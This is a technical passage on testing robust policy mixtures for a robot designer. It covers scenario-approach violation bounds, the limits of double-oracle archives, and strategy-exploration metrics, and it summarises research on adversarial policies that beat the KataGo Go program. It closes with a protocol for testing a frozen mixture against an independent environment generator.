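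Their theory works without convexity, as long as a new draw leaves the design unchanged whenever the design already handles it. A linear program with a fixed tie-breaking rule meets this condition. Retraining a neural network on the enlarged set usually doesn't meet it, because one more maze changes the network's parameters even if the robot could already solve that maze. The calculation above therefore needs policies that the designer fixed before making the draws.

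### What a low violation rate leaves open

The 5% is a share of the generator's random draws, so a policy that fails in every maze with a long dead end can pass the test if such mazes make up 1% of the draws. The policy could also still have a good average return.

A low violation rate also doesn't show how severe the violations are. *Probabilistic guarantees on the objective value for the scenario approach* (2022) adds a limit on the rate of change to turn a violation probability into a bound on the worst case. This bound can be weak with six parameters. Suppose the designer draws them uniformly from 0 to 1 and the rate limit is $L=1$. If one environment falls short of the level by $D$, all environments within $D$ of it also fall short. That region has a volume of at least $D^6$, even if the environment is in a corner of the space. If at most 5% of the space falls short, $D$ can be as large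 as 0.61. Reducing this bound to 0.05 would take about 295 million random draws with a frozen mixture, compared with a million points on a grid.

One remedy is to leave a safety margin. *Margin theory for the scenario-based approach to robust optimization in high dimension* (2023) illustrates this with a circle described by its infinitely many tangent lines. In its example, a point is on the right side of all five sampled lines but on the wrong side of 20% of the rest. Requiring the point to stay some distance inside the five lines keeps it within the circle. For a mixture, the equivalent is to promise a level below the computed one, but choosing a margin that covers every environment again requires knowing how quickly returns can change.

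### Why an archive is not a random sample

The theorem behind the calculation above does not apply to a double-oracle archive, even one with 385 environments, because it requires independent draws from one fixed distribution. The search adds each environment to the archive because the current policy mixture does badly in it, so each addition depends on the policies and environments that came before.

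Suppose we solve the linear program for $N+1$ random draws. Usually at most $d$ of them affect the solution, meaning that removing any other draw would leave it unchanged. If we instead solve the program for only the first $N$ draws, the last draw can fall below the computed level only if it is one of those $d$. All the draws come from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to be one of the $d$, and the average chance of a violation is at most $d/(N+1)$. For five policies and 385 draws, that is 1.3%.

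The search picked the last environment in the archive because the mixture did badly there, so that environment is not interchangeable with the others. It is also unclear what a 5% violation rate would mean, since the archive defines no distribution from which to draw the next environment.

The error can go in either direction. If the search was thorough, the archive is much harder than a random sample, and the mixture may violate its level less often than the formula allows. But if 380 of the search's 385 attempts were variations of one dead end, the mixture scores well on dead ends and the archive provides almost no evidence about anything else.

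The designer can still use both archived and random environments by adding 385 new random draws to the linear program after the policies and the archive are complete. The archived environments then act as fixed extra constraints, which don't affect the proof because none of them depends on the new draws. The resulting level holds in every archived environment, and with 99% confidence at most 5% of random environments fall below it. That 5% limit can grow if the robot meets environments with different frequencies from those in the sample. For example, if some kinds of environment are up to four times as common in use, the limit becomes 20%.

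### Whether the list covers the game

Researchers who study games by simulation call the choice of what to add next the strategy exploration problem. They want a short list that represents the full game well. In *Evaluating Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, Wang, Ma and Wellman (2022) measure how well the lists do this by how much the players could gain by deviating from the best pair of mixtures the lists allow. This measure is similar to Zhang and colleagues' population exploitability. It is zero exactly when the lists contain an equilibrium of the full game.

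Even a perfect score doesn't guarantee that the designer's mixture is safe. Suppose that policies A and B both earn 0.5 in environment 1, while in environment 2 A earns 0.9 and B earns 0.1. A list with only environment 1 is enough to form an equilibrium of the full game, which pairs A with environment 1. But A and B tie on that list, so the linear program may return B, whose true worst case is 0.1. The computed value of 0.5 is correct for the full game, but B doesn't guarantee it. The designer therefore has to test the chosen mixture as well as the list.

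Comparisons between methods can mislead when each method uses its own rule for choosing the mixture to score. Wang and colleagues give an example in which fictitious play appeared to be ahead of the double-oracle loop for this reason, although both had found exactly the same strategies. They recommend using one rule for all methods. For environment generators, the equivalent is to run each generator against the same frozen mixture for the same number of episodes.

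Another common shortcut is to pool the strategies from all the methods under test and look for the best deviation within the pool, much as Xu and colleagues did for MIRROR. In one of Wang and colleagues' poker tests, this ranked the methods in the wrong order, giving fictitious play the lower regret even though its regret against exact best responses was higher. A method looks good in such a test if none of the others found the strategies that exploit it.

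A varied list also doesn't remove the need for a search. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023) prove in *Policy Space Diversity for Non-Transitive Games* that a list can have a wider range of payoffs without being any closer to an equilibrium of the full game, and can get closer without a wider range. Two mazes that give every listed policy the same return may also affect the next policy very differently.

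### New attacks after nine rounds of defence in Go

The most thorough test of whether repeated defence exhausts the possible attacks comes from Go, a board game in which two players place stones and capture groups by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, plays far better than people do. In July 2026, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat it two games to one with a two-stone head start, and The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that he wasn't confident he could do so consistently.

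Yet KataGo has weaknesses that its ordinary results don't reveal. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) introduced an adversary trained only to beat KataGo. It won 97% of its games against one version, although amateurs could easily beat the adversary. Its main method, the cyclic attack, leads KataGo to form a ring of stones and wrongly treat the ring as safe. One of the researchers learned to win this way without a computer's help.

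In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. The first was already in place, as KataGo's developers had added positions from known attacks to its training. For the second, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds of training KataGo against the latest adversary and then training the adversary against the improved KataGo. For the third, they built a program with a different kind of neural network, a vision transformer. They tested each defence by training adversaries against a frozen copy of the program. In the table, "visits" measures how much KataGo searches ahead before each move.

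| Defence | Attack | Visits | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known positions, December 2023 | A new attack using a gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Known positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Known positions, May 2024 | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Cyclic, by the ninth-round adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Cyclic, by a separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
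| Nine rounds | The same separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The nine rounds taught KataGo to handle the attacks it had seen. With a moderate amount of search, each version soon won more than 95% of its games against the adversary it had trained on, and it generally beat the earlier ones too. Testing only against these old adversaries would have made the problem look nearly solved. But the separately trained adversary still won 81% of its games at 512 visits, after training with less than 5% of the compute used to train the program it beat.

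More search did help against this adversary, whose win rate fell to 4% at 4,096 visits. The defences increased the computing needed for attacks but didn't rule them out. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against a known attack took less computing than finding a new one. Over their nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computing as training the defenders.

In rounds five, six and eight, the adversary did rather poorly against the latest KataGo. The ninth adversary, which trained for longer, beat the latest version and all the earlier ones, so Tseng and colleagues think the previous adversaries had got stuck. Someone who had stopped after round eight might have wrongly concluded that the defence was working.

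Most of the new attacks were variations on the old one. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, an online discussion of these results, KataGo's developer pointed out that the separately trained adversary and the one that beat the vision transformer both still used cyclic groups. He doubted that the particular variant meant much. People who understand the idea find the variations about equally easy to handle. KataGo had learned to deal with many examples without learning what they had in common, so a policy can defeat a long list of attacks and still have the general weakness.

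Go is an imperfect model of the robot's problem because a Go adversary reacts during the game, while a maze stays fixed. Each defence also produced a single network, trained mainly on games against itself and the latest adversary, rather than an equilibrium mixture over stored versions. Tseng and colleagues suggest PSRO as a possible remedy but did not test it. The experiments are strong evidence against judging a policy by the attacks it has already trained on, but weaker evidence about how a double-oracle mixture would hold up.

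### A search the mixture has not faced before

The designer can apply the same kind of test to a mixture. It needs a second generator that nobody used to train the policies or build the archive:

1. Freeze the policies, their weights and the archive.
2. Set up the second generator with its own code. If a language model writes the environments, use a different model and prompt.
3. Draw 90 environments from it at random and record the mixture's lowest return.
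4. Start several new searches against the mixture, drawing a new policy for every episode.
5. Record the lowest return found after 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 environments.
6. Run the worst environments again on new episodes, and report how far the result lies below the worst archived return.

The random draws give the 5% guarantee for the second generator's distribution, and the searches are meant to find cases that the guarantee doesn't cover. Environments from both need the same solvability checks as the training environments.

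Running the worst environments again corrects a bias caused by payoff noise. Suppose the mixture succeeds 70% of the time in every one of 1,000 environments. With 100 episodes in each, the lowest measured success rate will be around 55% by chance. Without new episodes, the designer would report a gap of 15 percentage points that doesn't exist.

The second search should also use a different method from the first. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) compares several ways to look for failures. The Go attacks came from reinforcement learning, and ISMCTS-BR learns a best response using a tree search that takes a lot of compute. MADRID needs no training. It keeps the most damaging setting found so far in each of many categories and makes small changes to those settings. MADRID suits a second search well because it looks for many kinds of failure, whereas an adversary trained by reinforcement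 learning can settle on one weakness.

Suppose that the worst archived return is 0.55 and the searches give the following results, after new episodes have confirmed each figure.

| Environments tried | Lowest return, original generator | Lowest return, second generator |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| 1,000 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| 10,000 | 0.54 | 0.41 |

With the original generator alone, the designer would report a gap of 0.01 and might consider the archive complete. The second generator raises the gap to 0.14, and its results are still falling, so a longer search would probably find a worse environment. A flat curve is more reassuring, but it can also mean the search is stuck, as it was in the eighth round of the Go experiments.

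A test with a known answer helps tell these cases apart. The designer can run the same search against an older mixture, from before the loop found one of its worst environments. If the search needs 5,000 attempts to rediscover a failure of that size, a curve that has been flat for 1,000 attempts is only weak evidence that no such failure remains.

The failures also show whether to improve the search or the generator. If the original generator could have produced the maze with a return of 0.41, the first search missed it and needs more effort or a different method. If it couldn't, the designer has to widen the range of environments it can produce. Transfer tests such as COvolve's second town don't show this, because they measure average performance in environments that nobody chose for their difficulty.

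Neither generator can reveal simulator error. To find it, the designer has to build some of the worst environments physically, run the robot in them and compare the real returns with the simulated ones. If the two never differ by more than 0.05, the designer can lower the promised level by 0.05 to cover the error, but a few comparisons don't prove that the limit holds everywhere. The scenario approach can also use real settings instead of a simulator. In Schnitzer and colleagues' example, each environment is a day with new weather on which someone flies the drone outside. Ninety randomly chosen days would support the 5% guarantee, provided that later days come from the same distribution and the operator can measure each day's return accurately.

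Once the designer repairs the mixture using the failures from this test, the second generator is no longer independent. Its environments are part of the training set, like the old adversaries in Go, and a good score on them shows only that the repair worked. Certifying the repaired mixture requires new random draws and another search, ideally with a generator that was not used in the repair.
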